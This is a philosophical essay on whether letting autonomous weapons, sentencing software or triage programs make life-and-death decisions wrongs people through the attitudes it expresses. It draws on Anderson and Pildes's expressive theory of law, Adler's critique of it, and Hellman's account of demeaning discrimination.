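# The expressive objection to letting machines kill, sentence and triage

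## What is an expressive wrong?

The expressive objection to machine decision-making is the claim that letting a machine decide whether a person lives, dies or goes to prison can wrong that person because of the attitude that doing so expresses toward them. It draws on expressive theories, which judge acts, laws or policies at least partly by the attitudes they express toward people. American legal scholars have used such theories to explain why courts strike down laws that treat a racial group as inferior or that favour a religion. Critics of automation make a similar complaint about autonomous weapons (which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision), software that sets criminal sentences, and programs that decide which patients get scarce treatment.

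Three pairs of invented cases help to isolate the complaint. In these matched cases, a human and a machine reach the same outcome, so only the manner of deciding differs. In the first pair, an enemy gunner is shelling a town from a hilltop. Either a pilot finds him, checks that he is a lawful target and kills him with a missile, or an autonomous weapon finds him and kills him with the same missile at the same moment. In the second, a woman pleads guilty to armed robbery. Either a judge reads her file and gives her six years, or a program processes the same file and returns six years, which a clerk enters. In the third, two patients with failing lungs reach a hospital that has one free ventilator. Either a doctor gives it to the patient with the better chance of surviving, and the other dies, or a scoring program picks the same patient from the same test results.

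Many people feel that the gunner, the robber and the dying patient have a complaint in the machine version that they don't have in the human one, even though nobody made a mistake about them. The robber serves the same six years, and the gunner dies of the same wounds. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, reports that defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a Hellfire missile does the same thing to a body whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that a judge or doctor who hands a high-stakes decision to an AI system risks degrading the defendant or patient even if human experts would have reached the same conclusion every time.

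The cases assume that the machine is accurate because defenders of the expressive objection want it to hold even if the technology stops making errors. They don't have to believe that any existing system is accurate. Susienka reviews the record of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, which made more false alarms about Black defendants and missed more reoffenders among white ones (its owner rejects many of the criticisms). That is a good reason not to rely on COMPAS, but it lapses if somebody builds a better program. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross separates objections based on the limits of the technology from ethical objections that hold whatever the technology can do. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn campaigners that if the case against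 these weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once they can. Sparrow already thinks that they might do so more reliably than people in a few settings, such as operations against tanks or warships in a confined area.

An expressive wrong is easiest to see in ordinary rudeness. A man holds out his hand to a colleague at a meeting, and the colleague looks at it and turns away. The man loses no money or health, and if nobody else was watching, his reputation is intact, but the colleague has still wronged him. In *Freedom and Resentment*, an essay on blame and free will, Strawson (1963) observed that in much of our conduct the injury lies mainly or entirely in the attitude we show, and gave deliberate rudeness, studied indifference and insult as examples. He also described a mixed case. Someone who treads on my hand by accident while trying to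 help me may hurt me as much as someone who does it in contemptuous disregard of my existence, but the contempt gives me reason for a kind and degree of resentment that the accident does not.

The legal version of the idea comes from Anderson and Pildes's *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), which holds that a person suffers an expressive harm when others treat her according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her. Suppose a woman finds her lawn covered in beer bottles. If her neighbours thoughtlessly tossed them there, she has an ugly lawn, a tedious job and the neighbours' disregard for her interests. If a strong wind knocked over the neighbours' bin and blew the bottles across, she has only the ugly lawn and the job. The disregard is the expressive harm, and the neighbours can cause it through thoughtlessness, without meaning to tell her anything.

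An expressive wrong is a wrong that consists in what an act expresses about a person, apart from its further effects. The term is better than "expressive harm", because "harm" suggests that the person's life has gone worse in some further way. Some philosophers doubt that there can be expressive wrongs. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* examines the view that an act wrongs someone by going against one of their interests. Harmless wrongs are an obvious difficulty for this view, but someone who holds it can still accept expressive wrongs by counting an interest in how others regard us, and Anderson and Pildes speak of people's "expressive interests". Supporters and opponents of the view would then disagree about why a snub is wrong, but agree that the reason has nothing to do with pain or money.

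### Hurt feelings and bad consequences

It seems that an act can wrong someone by what it expresses even if that person never feels hurt. Otherwise, there would be no complaint for the gunner who never learns what fired the missile, the patient who is unconscious when she loses the ventilator, or the robber who is told that a judge chose her sentence. Sparrow gives the example of mutilating enemy corpses, which people widely regard as a war crime although the dead cannot suffer from it. Sparrow thinks the act is wrong because it expresses profound disrespect for the dead person's humanity. Mutilation can also make families suffer and lead soldiers to mistreat the living, but most people would probably condemn a mutilation that nobody ever discovered.

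The feeling can also occur without the wrong. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a participant thinking aloud about automated decisions said sarcastically of an employee whom a system had turned down for promotion, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" The remark is evidence of how such decisions strike people, but it leaves open whether the employer slighted anyone. Strawson's discussion of excuses explains how someone can feel wronged without having been wronged. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" don't lessen the pain in a trodden hand, but they remove the ground for resentment because they show that there was no ill will. Resentment can be mistaken in this way only because it concerns something outside itself, the attitude that the other person's act expressed.

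An expressive wrong is also distinct from any harm its message goes on to cause. Prisoners might despise courts that sentence by software, and patients might avoid hospitals that ration care by score, but an official who cares only about consequences can already count these effects. Anderson and Pildes separate them from expressive harm, which on their account comes from acting on a principle that expresses the wrong attitude. If expressive theories are right, they argue, such state action is wrong regardless of its cultural or material consequences. A rough test is to imagine that the decision stays secret forever, so that no message reaches anyone, and ask whether the affected person still has a complaint. The common warning that robot strikes will breed hatred where they happen fails this test. It may well be true and important, but it is a forecast, and it would give no reason to object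 if the hatred never appeared.

### Other objections to machine deciders

Writers on autonomous weapons often group several complaints under "dignity", and Sharkey (2018) notes that a number of critics object to relying on the word at all. Leveringhaus (2022), however, separates the dignity argument from two others, that these weapons create gaps in responsibility and that they replace human agency with artificial agency. An account that covers weapons, courts and hospitals needs to distinguish the expressive objection from three related objections.

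One objection is that machines cannot act for moral reasons. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) points out that a robot can have neither right nor wrong reasons for killing someone. In the machine version of the strike, then, nobody weighs the gunner's death at the moment of the attack. This objection is about what does or doesn't happen in the decider, so it would be true of the weapon whatever anyone took its use to mean.

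The responsibility objection is that when a machine makes a mistake, there may be nobody the victim can fairly hold to account. It applies most naturally to mistakes, so Susienka distinguishes it from her own argument about correct decisions. Legislators could partly meet the objection by making a commander or a hospital director answerable for whatever the system does.

Another claim is that people have a right to be heard by a human. The robber could explain herself to that person, who might change their mind as a result. A court could satisfy that right with a hearing before a judge. Susienka defends a related right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, but she derives it from what respect requires, so her case for it depends on the other arguments.

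A variation on the ventilator case shows that the responsibility objection can hold while the expressive one fails. Suppose a hospital's doctors favored donors' relatives when allocating ventilators. When this comes out, patients' groups demand a scoring program that uses only medical data. The hospital installs it, and everyone in town understands the change as a promise that no patient's life will count for more than another's. Because of an oversight in the contract that nobody could reasonably have spotted, neither the hospital, the doctors nor the supplier has to answer for any particular allocation. A family whose father dies without a ventilator can rightly object that somebody ought to answer for the decision and nobody does, but they can't plausibly claim that the hospital treated him as worth less than other patients, since it adopted the program to prevent such treatment.

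The example works only if the oversight is innocent. If the hospital had chosen the program so that no one would have to face a grieving family, the missing accountability would itself be evidence of indifference, and the family would have both complaints. In practice the two objections will often occur together, which is part of why people confuse them.

The expressive objection can hold where all the others fail, even when no machine is involved. A judge might hear the robber out, take full responsibility for the sentence and give her the correct six years, but remark that people from her estate are all the same. He is a human being who acts for reasons, and he has still insulted her. Defense One makes the parallel point about war, where some soldiers kill out of racism and hatred. Having a person make a decision doesn't guarantee what attitude it will express, so any comparison with machines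 has to include contemptuous humans as well as conscientious ones.

### Missing respect and disrespect

Critics of machine deciders make two similar claims, that a machine's decision fails to express respect for the person and that it expresses disrespect. The wind that scattered the bottles showed the owner of the lawn no respect, but it did not insult her. The same seems true of a machine. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) observes that machines cannot hold contempt, animosity or disrespect if they are not conscious, and that an algorithm's decision might therefore not count as wrongful discrimination on theories that locate the wrong in the decider's state of mind. The scoring program does not look down on the patient, so any disrespect belongs to the people or institution that put it in charge. How an institution can express an attitude is a separate problem.

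Sparrow makes both claims, each under a different assumption about the robot. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war a killer must relate to the victim as one person to another. If we think of the robot as the killer, that relationship is missing. If we think of it as a tool, the relationship exists between the gunner and the officer who launched the weapon, but Sparrow argues that it is disrespectful because of what people take it to mean to send a robot to kill someone. Susienka objects mainly to the absence of recognition respect, the respect that people can claim simply as human moral agents. She says that giving it requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, which a machine cannot do.

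An argument from missing respect may also count against many human decisions. Defense One doubts that many soldiers think about the moral worth of the person in their sights; at most they check that the target is legal. Sparrow gives the example of a missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing whom he will kill. If a decision is wrong whenever nobody involved considers the person as an individual, then much ordinary warfare is wrong for the same reason, and so, presumably, are many sentences that tired judges hand down on busy mornings. Some critics of machine decisions will accept that. Others can reply, as Defense One also mentions, that a human could at least have acted from respect, though it is not obvious why that possibility should matter much in the missile officer's case if nobody acted on it.

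The claim that disrespect is present avoids this comparison because it does not depend on most human decision-makers being attentive. But anyone who makes it has to show that there is an insult, and pointing to an absence is not enough. For example, a stranger who passes us in the street without a greeting has done nothing wrong.

A friend who doesn't greet you snubs you, because friends owe each other a greeting and both know it. Anderson and Pildes allow for such cases when they say that a failure to communicate, in a context that demands a response, can repudiate a relationship. Missing respect therefore becomes an expressive wrong when the person had a claim to some sign of regard and withholding it shows contempt or indifference. The robber who gets her six years from a clerk can fairly argue that the court owed her a judge's attention. But the sentence is an insult only if withholding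 that attention also showed how little she mattered to the court. That is easy to believe if the court bought the software to get through its cases faster, and much harder if it bought the software because its judges had been giving one robber two years and the next one ten.

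## How can a law or policy express an attitude?

If sentencing software insults the robber only when the court bought it for a bad reason, the insult must come from the court's reason and not from the program. Anderson and Pildes developed a theory that our reasons for acting express attitudes toward people, and applied it first to individuals and then to states. The theory offers an explanation of how an institution, which feels nothing, could hold anyone in contempt. Strudler (2001), in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, called it the dominant expressive theory among legal academics.

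### Expression, causation and communication

Anderson and Pildes use "expression" to mean showing a state of mind in speech or action. A shrug can express indifference, and protesters who burn a flag can express the belief that a war is wrong. On this account, expressing an attitude is also part of having it. If a father never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to help her, we say he doesn't love her. When he does help her for that reason, the help makes his love real and lets her recognise it. He may still express it badly, like a suitor whose clumsy attentions drive away the person he adores.

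Expressing a state of mind is different from being caused by it. Excitement sends some people with narcolepsy to sleep, but their sleep doesn't express excitement. Something can also express a state of mind that didn't cause it, as when cheerful musicians play sad music. Likewise, if lawmakers who bear Black citizens no ill will take away their vote purely to please white constituents, the law still expresses contempt.

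Expression also differs from communication, because communicating a state of mind requires intending that others recognise it by recognising that very intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to get away with a stolen purse, although she hopes nobody notices. This matters for machine deciders because institutions rarely adopt them to communicate anything. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon wants to destroy targets, and he may hope that the enemy never learns what hit them. If only communication could wrong people, the expressive objection would not apply to him.

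The examples don't fit together neatly, because the shoplifter's glances reveal an intention she really has, whereas nobody needs to be sad for the music to be sad. Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, points out that if expression brings a mental state into the open, as Anderson and Pildes also claim, then the state has to exist. He also mentions a looser sense, in which people can express attitudes they don't hold by doing what would normally or conventionally indicate them. A critic of autonomous weapons who relies on the strict sense has to find contempt or indifference in somebody's reasons or habits. On the looser sense, the critic only has to show that using the weapon conventionally indicates contempt, but must then explain why that matters if nobody feels any.

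### The test

Anderson and Pildes define an attitude toward a person as a set of dispositions to notice things about her, to feel emotions about her, and to take her into account when deliberating and acting. A loving parent notices when a toddler pokes a key into an electrical socket, is alarmed, and so sees the danger as an urgent reason to act. An attitude therefore gives us reasons, and we express it when we act on them. Some attitudes also rule out reasons. People who regard one another as equal citizens, for example, will refuse to treat the subordination of a racial group as a reason to classify anyone by race.

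Their test is therefore whether a person with the right attitudes toward people would accept the goal of an act as a reason to do it.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, a woman doesn't visit her mother in hospital because she wants to avoid passing on a contagious illness. That is permissible and perhaps required. If she stays away to spare herself the unpleasantness of the ward, she is callous. Her act is the same in both versions, so there can't be a general rule against it. Avoiding unpleasantness is also an innocent goal, since nobody would mind if she switched off the television for that reason. The fault lies in treating her own comfort as a reason for not visiting her mother.

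A footnote to the example covers the case where the callous daughter happens to be contagious. She still ought to stay away, because she has a duty not to endanger her mother, even though her actual reason for staying away is bad. The test therefore judges someone's acting for a particular reason, and she may have done something she should have done for a better reason.

Anderson and Pildes argue that people who follow this theory must still attend to results, because consequences matter to people and no one can respect people while disregarding what happens to them. They compare expressive principles to the rules of grammar, which constrain how we speak without giving us the aim of producing as many grammatical sentences as possible. Similarly, a benevolent person aims at other people's good rather than at being benevolent. A goal is also an acceptable reason for an act only if the act has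 no side effects serious enough to count decisively against it.

The theory leaves open which attitudes are right. Anderson and Pildes concede that it is no substitute for a substantive moral or political philosophy. In constitutional law, they take the answer from principles such as equal citizenship and religious toleration. Anyone who applies their test to a machine needs a view of what we owe the gunner or the patient, and much of the disagreement about letting machines decide will turn out to be about what we owe these people.

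### How a state can have an attitude

The sociologist Max Weber denied that any collective personality "acts", and many economists would agree. If only individuals have attitudes, a defence ministry can't hold anybody in contempt. Anderson and Pildes answer this objection by drawing on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's work on what it takes for people to do something together.

Anderson and Pildes hold that a group has a belief, purpose or attitude if and only if its members have jointly committed themselves to expressing it as a body. They generalise from a case in which snow has buried a street and every resident starts digging. Each may want the street clear, know that the others want it too, and even plan her digging around theirs. But they are not yet clearing it together, because any of them could go indoors and the rest would have no right to complain. Once they agree to do the job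 jointly, each has a claim on the others, and they can speak of what "we" are doing.

A group can have an attitude that none of its members share. Suppose everyone on a street dislikes one neighbour, but they agree not to let personal dislikes guide the residents' association. The association invites him to its parties and is friendly to him, even though none of its members are. By the same reasoning, a hospital board could be indifferent to its patients even if every member is kind.

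Hundreds of legislators can vote for the same bill for different reasons, which makes it hard to identify the legislature's purpose. Anderson and Pildes look to the legislature's own conventions for identifying its purpose rather than adding up its members' motives. In the United States Congress, members give most weight, after the bill's text, to official committee reports, and they also defer to what the sponsors say the bill is for. Public-choice theorists, who study politics with the tools of economics, object that a different order of voting might have produced a different winner, so the law that passed can't represent a collective will. Anderson and Pildes reply that such a law is still fully valid, and if courts can treat it as the legislature's law, they can treat it as having the legislature's purpose. We can also attribute purposes to laws that are messy compromises, just as we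 do to individuals, who are often confused and ambivalent.

Neither the person or state that acts nor the people affected have the final say about what the act expresses. Anderson and Pildes describe a white hotel guest who hands his car keys to a Black man near the entrance, taking him for the valet despite his suit and briefcase. The guest has insulted the man, however sincerely he protests that he meant no offence. In *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), Black residents objected to a barrier that closed a white neighbourhood to through traffic, most of it Black drivers, and testified that it humiliated them. The Supreme Court upheld the barrier. Anderson and Pildes don't say whether the Court was right, but they agree that the residents' reaction could not settle the matter.

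A whole society can get the meaning of its practices wrong. Anderson and Pildes point out that men in American offices used to compliment female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this respectful. Feminists argued that it treated the women as decoration, since the men would never have treated one another that way. On this view, public meaning depends on how an act fits with a community's other practices and its history. People may not have recognised the meaning yet, but they must be able to if they look hard enough.

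This creates a problem for the account of groups. Blackburn observes that Gilbert's joint commitments have to be open, meaning that all the members know about them. A council can't openly commit itself to an attitude it doesn't know it has, yet Anderson and Pildes want to hold councils to account for such attitudes. Blackburn also doubts that every expressive wrong involves a principle. Teenagers who blare a car horn at night to call a friend are being inconsiderate, but they have simply forgotten their neighbours and aren't following a principle about them. Strudler replies that Anderson and Pildes never limited expressive wrongs to acts motivated by a vicious principle. That seems a fair defence of what they say about individuals, but it doesn't solve the problem with groups.

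The simplest repair is to drop the requirement of joint commitment for disrespect. Blackburn remarks that the teenagers could not have acted as they did if they had respected their neighbours. We can judge an institution in the same way. Its decision procedures produce reasons, minutes and budgets, and we can ask whether an institution that respected the people affected could have acted on those reasons or left the same questions unasked. This version also better suits cases where machines decide, since hardly any hospital or ministry will ever commit itself to despising people, but many might buy a system without thinking much about the people it affects.

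### The Richmond annexation

Anderson and Pildes think that judges already recognise expressive harms, and that the clearest evidence would be a case in which a court rejects a policy for its purpose but accepts its results. Such cases are rare because officials with bad purposes usually want bad results too. Anderson and Pildes's best example comes from Richmond, Virginia.

In 1970, 52 per cent of Richmond's population was Black. The city then annexed neighbouring land, which reduced the share to 42 per cent. Voters across the whole city chose all nine council members, so a white majority could win every seat if people voted along racial lines. The city later switched to nine separate wards, four of them with large Black majorities. Black voters could then expect to control about 44 per cent of the seats, slightly more than their share of the population.

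The Voting Rights Act of 1965 barred places like Richmond from changing their elections if the change had either the purpose or the effect of abridging the right to vote on account of race. In *City of Richmond v. United States* (1975), the Supreme Court decided that the new arrangement had no discriminatory effect. But it held that the annexation would still be unlawful if the city had carried it out in order to discriminate, and sent the case back for the lower courts to examine the city's purpose. To explain how a city could break the law by aiming at a legal result, the justices wrote that official action taken to discriminate against Black people on account of their race had no legitimacy at all, and they referred to Congress's power to prevent "gross racial slurs".

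Anderson and Pildes stress that this is the language of insult, and that the Court didn't ask whether any Black voter felt insulted. The case is good evidence that judges sometimes reason as the theory predicts, but it is a less clear example of purely expressive reasoning than they suggest. Black residents went from a majority of the city to a minority, and so lost the prospect of outvoting everyone else. The Court did not count this as a discriminatory effect, but many people would call it a material loss. A consequentialist could also defend a ban on racist purposes as a precaution, since policies with such purposes generally do damage somewhere. As the article went to press, the Court voted five to four to confine the Richmond ruling to annexations. Anderson and Pildes accept that a court can decide a case on expressive grounds and be mistaken.

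### Adler's objection

The legal scholar Matthew Adler criticized expressive theories at length in the same volume of the law review, in *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* (2000). He starts by asking what people mean when they call a law meaningful. A law might have meaning in the way that a sentence does, or in the way that dark clouds mean rain. Adler took his opponents to mean something like the first. One of them, the law professor Dan Kahan, had argued that imprisonment sends a message of condemnation that a fine does not. Pildes had written of the "social messages" that a state conveys when it draws a voting district in a bizarre shape for racial reasons.

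Adler also required the link between meaning and morality to be more than causal. Utilitarians don't hold an expressive theory just because they can tell an official to make an announcement that will have the best results. Adler's main argument proceeds by elimination. As Koppelman (2001) summarises it in *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, Adler begins with the simplest utilitarianism, on which only the satisfaction of preferences matters, and adds or refines moral considerations one by one. He works through other consequentialist theories, theories of duty and theories of politics, and never finds that a law's meaning matters in its own right. A government that declares some of its citizens inferior may damage their self-respect or their standing with others, but whether it does will depend on such things as whether anyone hears the declaration.

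Anderson and Pildes replied that Adler had confused expression with communication. A state that gives Black people separate and underfunded facilities expresses contempt for them, and the contempt doesn't depend on translating the policy into a sentence such as "Black people are inferior". They added that professing an attitude can even be a way of failing to express it. A well-meaning government that put up signs at public toilets saying that Jews are welcome would more likely express unease about them, because the signs would draw attention to their religion. If Adler looked only for laws that make statements, that would explain why he found little of moral interest.

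In *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler replies that he and Anderson and Pildes had "failed to join issue" because they were discussing different things. He distinguishes four kinds of theory that people call expressive, which concern the linguistic meaning of legal decisions, what the decisions indicate in the way that clouds indicate rain, their impact on the culture, or the attitudes they express. An act can express contempt without having any linguistic meaning, and someone who says "pass the salt" need not be expressing an attitude. Adler writes that his criticism had been explicitly limited to theories of linguistic meaning, and that he had neither challenged nor endorsed the kind of theory that Anderson and Pildes defend.

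Adler seems to be right about that, so his article leaves their theory largely unaffected. His argument does count against a popular way of putting the case against machines. A campaigner who says that robot weapons "send a message" faces his questions about who is sending it, whether anyone receives it, and what happens if nobody does. Someone who says that an army deployed the weapons because it didn't care who lived in the area can ignore those questions, but needs evidence of the army's motives.

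The remaining disagreement is over whether a state can wrong its citizens simply by giving them an inferior status in law. Anderson and Pildes think it can, while Adler thinks the status is bad only if it has bad effects. Koppelman tests Adler's view with King Rex, a bigot who has his officials stamp "BLACK" or "JEW" on people's papers and fine them for walking in the parks. Nobody else shares his views. A private fund repays every fine, and his victims think him an idiot and lose no self-esteem. If Adler is right, they have nothing to complain about, which is hard to believe.

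Koppelman also notes, as other critics had, that Anderson and Pildes's article explains how expressive judgments work but not why the attitudes behind an act should matter morally in themselves. He finds the missing reason in Rousseau and Hegel, who thought that the desire for recognition from other people is central to human life and that states exist partly to secure that recognition. He tells a story about Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice of the Supreme Court. Tourists who wandered into the justices' private lift took Marshall for the operator and asked for the first floor. He played along and enjoyed repeating the story for years. He doesn't seem to have suffered at all, but the tourists had insulted him, and they had good reason to be embarrassed when they realised who he was. The example shows how much of ordinary morality a utilitarian would have to explain away, though it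 won't convert a determined one, who can treat the wish for recognition as one preference among many.

### Three reasons for buying the same machine

Suppose three countries buy the autonomous weapon from the hilltop case. All three use it under the same rules and against the same kinds of target, and it is equally accurate for each.

The first country buys the weapon after an inquiry. Frightened crews had been killing farmers they mistook for gunmen, and in trials the weapon made fewer such mistakes. Here G is fewer wrongful deaths and A is letting the weapon select targets. Somebody who cared about the farmers would accept G as a reason to do A, just as a loving daughter would accept the risk of infection as a reason to stay away from the ward. The right attitudes have to extend to the gunner as well, and his death is not one of the wrongful deaths the ministry hopes to prevent. But if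 it is permissible to kill him at all, a person who respected him could still want his killers to use the means least likely to hit bystanders. Critics who think respect for the gunner requires a human decision will disagree about which attitude is right, and the test can't resolve that dispute.

The second country's reason is that the weapon costs less than training and paying pilots. Whether that reason is acceptable depends on what the ministry was willing to sacrifice to save the money. A hospital that buys the cheaper of two equally good scanners doesn't insult its patients. Similarly, if the ministry first checked that the weapon was at least as accurate as its pilots, and would have paid for pilots had it not been, then someone with the right attitudes could accept the saving as a reason. But if the ministry never tested the weapon's accuracy, or if it keeps human crews for operations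 near its own towns and uses the weapon only abroad, it is saving money by risking the safety of people whose lives it values too little.

Ministers in the third country buy the weapon because their pilots find it unpleasant to choose who will die, and because they dislike signing the orders. They resemble the daughter who avoids the hospital for her own comfort, and I think most people would judge them the same way. The unpleasantness is a fitting response to the seriousness of killing someone, and a minister who treats it as a nuisance to be removed isn't taking the deaths seriously. The verdict would change if the pilots were breaking down. A daughter who has panic attacks in hospitals isn't callous for staying away, particularly if she telephones every evening, and a ministry that wants to protect its pilots from lasting psychological injury is acting out of concern for them. It would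 still fail the test if it accepted that more farmers would die as a result.

The same weapon therefore passes in the first country, could pass or fail in the second, and fails in the third. These results also apply to courts and hospitals. A triage program may spare doctors a conversation they dread, or it may keep exhausted doctors from misreading the test results of patients who could survive.

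Institutions have several reasons at once and publicize the most respectable one. American courts therefore ask whether an official purpose is a pretext. Koppelman, discussing racist laws, suggests asking whether the law would have passed without the racism. If the ministry would never have bought the weapon but for the wish to spare its members discomfort, its stated aim of saving farmers shouldn't count as an answer to the expressive objection. A ministry's actions are better evidence of its reasons than its announcements. A ministry that really wanted fewer wrongful deaths would have counted them before the purchase, would keep counting afterwards, and would withdraw the weapon if the number rose.

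Failing the test doesn't mean that the third country should get rid of the weapon. Like the contagious daughter who stays away for a selfish reason, it may have done what it should have done, despite its reason. A new minister who reads the accident figures could keep the weapon for the first country's reason, and the expressive wrong would then end even though the weapon stayed in use. That may seem odd, but a snub also stops being a snub when we learn that the colleague who didn't shake hands had just burned his fingers. Critics can therefore use the test to condemn particular decisions to adopt a machine. To condemn every such decision, they would have to show either that no reason for handing over a life-and-death decision is ever good enough, or that the practice has a public meaning bad enough to condemn it whatever the reason.

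### Good reasons and bad public meanings

Two of Anderson and Pildes's examples look like policies with acceptable aims and an unacceptable public meaning. In one, a state rations petrol during a shortage by letting two groups of drivers fill up on different days. It could divide drivers by odd and even number plates, but it divides them by race because attendants can check that just as easily. Everyone gets the same amount of petrol, and the state isn't hostile to anybody. In the other, a town council celebrates Christmas by allowing only Christian symbols in the city square. The councillors just want to share their joy, but they have left non-Christians out of the "we" who are celebrating. Anderson and Pildes think both policies are wrong.

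It isn't clear that public meaning alone makes the policy wrong in either case. The petrol scheme fails the original test. Administrative convenience is a fine goal, but someone with the right attitudes would not accept it as a reason to sort citizens by race in a country with America's history, especially when number plates would do. The council fails the test too, though by an oversight, because people who saw their non-Christian neighbours as full members of the town would have noticed that the display left them out. History and convention matter because they are among the facts a respectful official would consider. Strudler makes the related point that segregated schools mean something different in a society with a racist past than they would in one without.

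Koppelman complains that Anderson and Pildes never address public meaning directly, because they are mostly interested in what it reveals about the actor's state of mind. He thinks public meaning can matter in its own right, and credits the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman with developing that view for equal protection law. But King Rex is a poor example for this purpose, because he is a racist, so his laws have a bad motive as well as a bad meaning. The story supports the claim that a law can be wrong without further harmful effects, but it doesn't show whether a bad meaning could be enough without a bad attitude.

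To separate the two, we need an example of an institution that acts for a good reason and without prejudice. Imagine a hospital that adopts a triage program because its doctors' errors have been killing patients. The program prints each patient's score on a wristband. Two generations earlier, the region's government had made members of a minority wear numbered bands and turned them away from hospitals according to the number. Elderly patients from that minority are horrified when they see the wristbands.

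If the managers knew the history and went ahead because the printer was already set up for wristbands, they have wronged those patients. Preventing deaths was a good reason to adopt the program, but no reason to print the score on people's wrists. If they didn't know but anyone who had consulted the patients would have told them, they are like the teenagers with the car horn. In both cases the public meaning counts against the policy, but it does so by revealing something the managers disregarded.

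It is harder to say what follows if the hospital could not have known what the bands meant, perhaps because all the records had burned and the survivors never spoke of it. Anderson and Pildes would probably say that the hospital has still expressed disrespect, since they think a foreigner who fails to shake someone's hand expresses disrespect even if he doesn't know the custom. Yet we normally stop resenting him once we learn that he didn't know, as Strawson's remarks on excuses would lead us to expect. The patients' horror makes sense, but their complaint seems to be against the old government more than against the hospital. The hospital loses this excuse once a patient has explained what the bands mean. Managers who then keep the bands to avoid the cost of a new printer are acting on a reason that no one who respected her would accept.

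## When does a decision procedure demean people?

The hospital that could not have known what its wristbands meant had no bad reason for using them. If it still wronged the patients, the wrong must lie in what it did to them, not in its reasons. Deborah Hellman's *When is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) defends a theory of this kind, which holds that distinguishing among people is wrong when it demeans any of them. Most distinctions demean nobody. States require drivers to be sixteen and lawyers to pass an exam, and a triage program could not work without telling patients apart. Hellman therefore has to explain which distinctions are demeaning.

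### Expression and power

Hellman (2014) restates the account in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*. An act, policy or practice demeans people if it expresses that they are less worthy of concern or respect than others, and if whoever is responsible for it has the power to put them down.

One of her examples is the clothing on Robben Island, where the South African government held Nelson Mandela. Black prisoners had to wear shorts, while white, Indian and mixed-race prisoners could wear long trousers. Shorts suited the climate, so the rule may have made the Black prisoners more comfortable. But in that society boys wore shorts and men did not. Under a government that ranked people by race, the rule gave Black men the status of children, and the prison had the power to enforce it.

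Hellman thinks the shorts demeaned the prisoners whatever anybody intended and however the prisoners felt. The shorts would have marked the same men as boys even if a quartermaster had issued them only because he had too many. Mandela had told the court at his trial that he was prepared to die for a free and democratic society, and Hellman thinks he kept his dignity in shorts. Similarly, she says Rosa Parks escaped humiliation by refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, but the city still demeaned her. Hellman compares demeaning to giving orders. A boss who tells an employee to do something has given an order even if the employee refuses, but an employee who tells the boss what to do has only made a rude request, even if the boss complies.

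History and social status help determine what an act expresses. Hellman imagines a school bus on which teenagers must sit at the back and small children near the driver. The rule resembles Montgomery's segregated seating, but it doesn't insult teenagers, who like the back of the bus and aren't excluded from the rest of public life. Times Higher Education's *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, a review of the book, describes an admissions officer who reads that students whose first names begin with D tend to get more Ds, and starts rejecting them. Rejecting a David for this reason is foolish, but there is no history of keeping people down because their names begin with D.

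Reinhardt (2024), in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, applies Hellman's theory to algorithms but rejects its requirement of power. She argues that people can demean others they have no power over by failing to express the respect they owe them. Hellman would call that an insult. The dispute makes little difference to the cases of the hilltop gunner, the robber and the patient, because the army, the court and the hospital have great power over them.

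### Unclear meanings

Segregated buses had an obvious meaning, but many policies are harder to interpret. In 2008, California's voters amended the state constitution to limit marriage to opposite-sex couples. A federal appeals court held that the amendment sent a message that gay men and lesbians had less worth, while supporters insisted it expressed a view only about marriage. Hellman thinks such disputes have a right answer, which a judge finds by looking for the best interpretation of a law in its culture. But if informed people who share a culture still disagree, there may be no best interpretation.

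The difficulty is greater for machines, because sentencing software has no settled meaning comparable to that of a boy's shorts. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) reports experiments in which members of legally protected groups responded more negatively to an algorithm when they thought it sorted people into social categories as a human would. But on Hellman's view, as on Anderson and Pildes's, people who read a practice this way could be mistaken, so surveys would not settle what the software means.

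The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raised a related problem about what an act must express to be demeaning. A law can disparage gay couples without denying that gay people have equal moral worth. If only a denial of equal worth counts as demeaning, the theory fails to cover many cases of discrimination. But if disparagement is enough, the theory can no longer rest simply on the principle that people matter equally. In her review of his book *Born Free and Equal?*, published under the same title in 2014, Hellman calls this criticism insightful.

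Hellman responded by recognising another way of expressing disrespect, which is to give too little consideration to someone's interests. A child who leaves dirty dishes around the kitchen shows disrespect for the parent who has to cook there, even though dirty dishes don't symbolise anything. Everyday thoughtlessness isn't serious enough to demean anyone. But Hellman argues that giving too little weight to someone's ability to work or marry may amount to denying that she is a person of equal standing. Her example is an employer who turns away a disabled worker because adapting the workplace would be expensive.

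This helps with machines, since a court can neglect a defendant's interests even if nobody agrees about what software symbolises. However, it moves Hellman closer to Anderson and Pildes by bringing back the question of how the decision-maker deliberated. It also requires a standard of adequate consideration. *No Disrespect* (Thomsen, 2023) quotes Lippert-Rasmussen's suspicion that respect is "parasitic" on a prior account of what morality requires. So neither Hellman's theory nor Anderson and Pildes's test can settle whether the gunner had a claim to a human decision.

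### Harm and attitude

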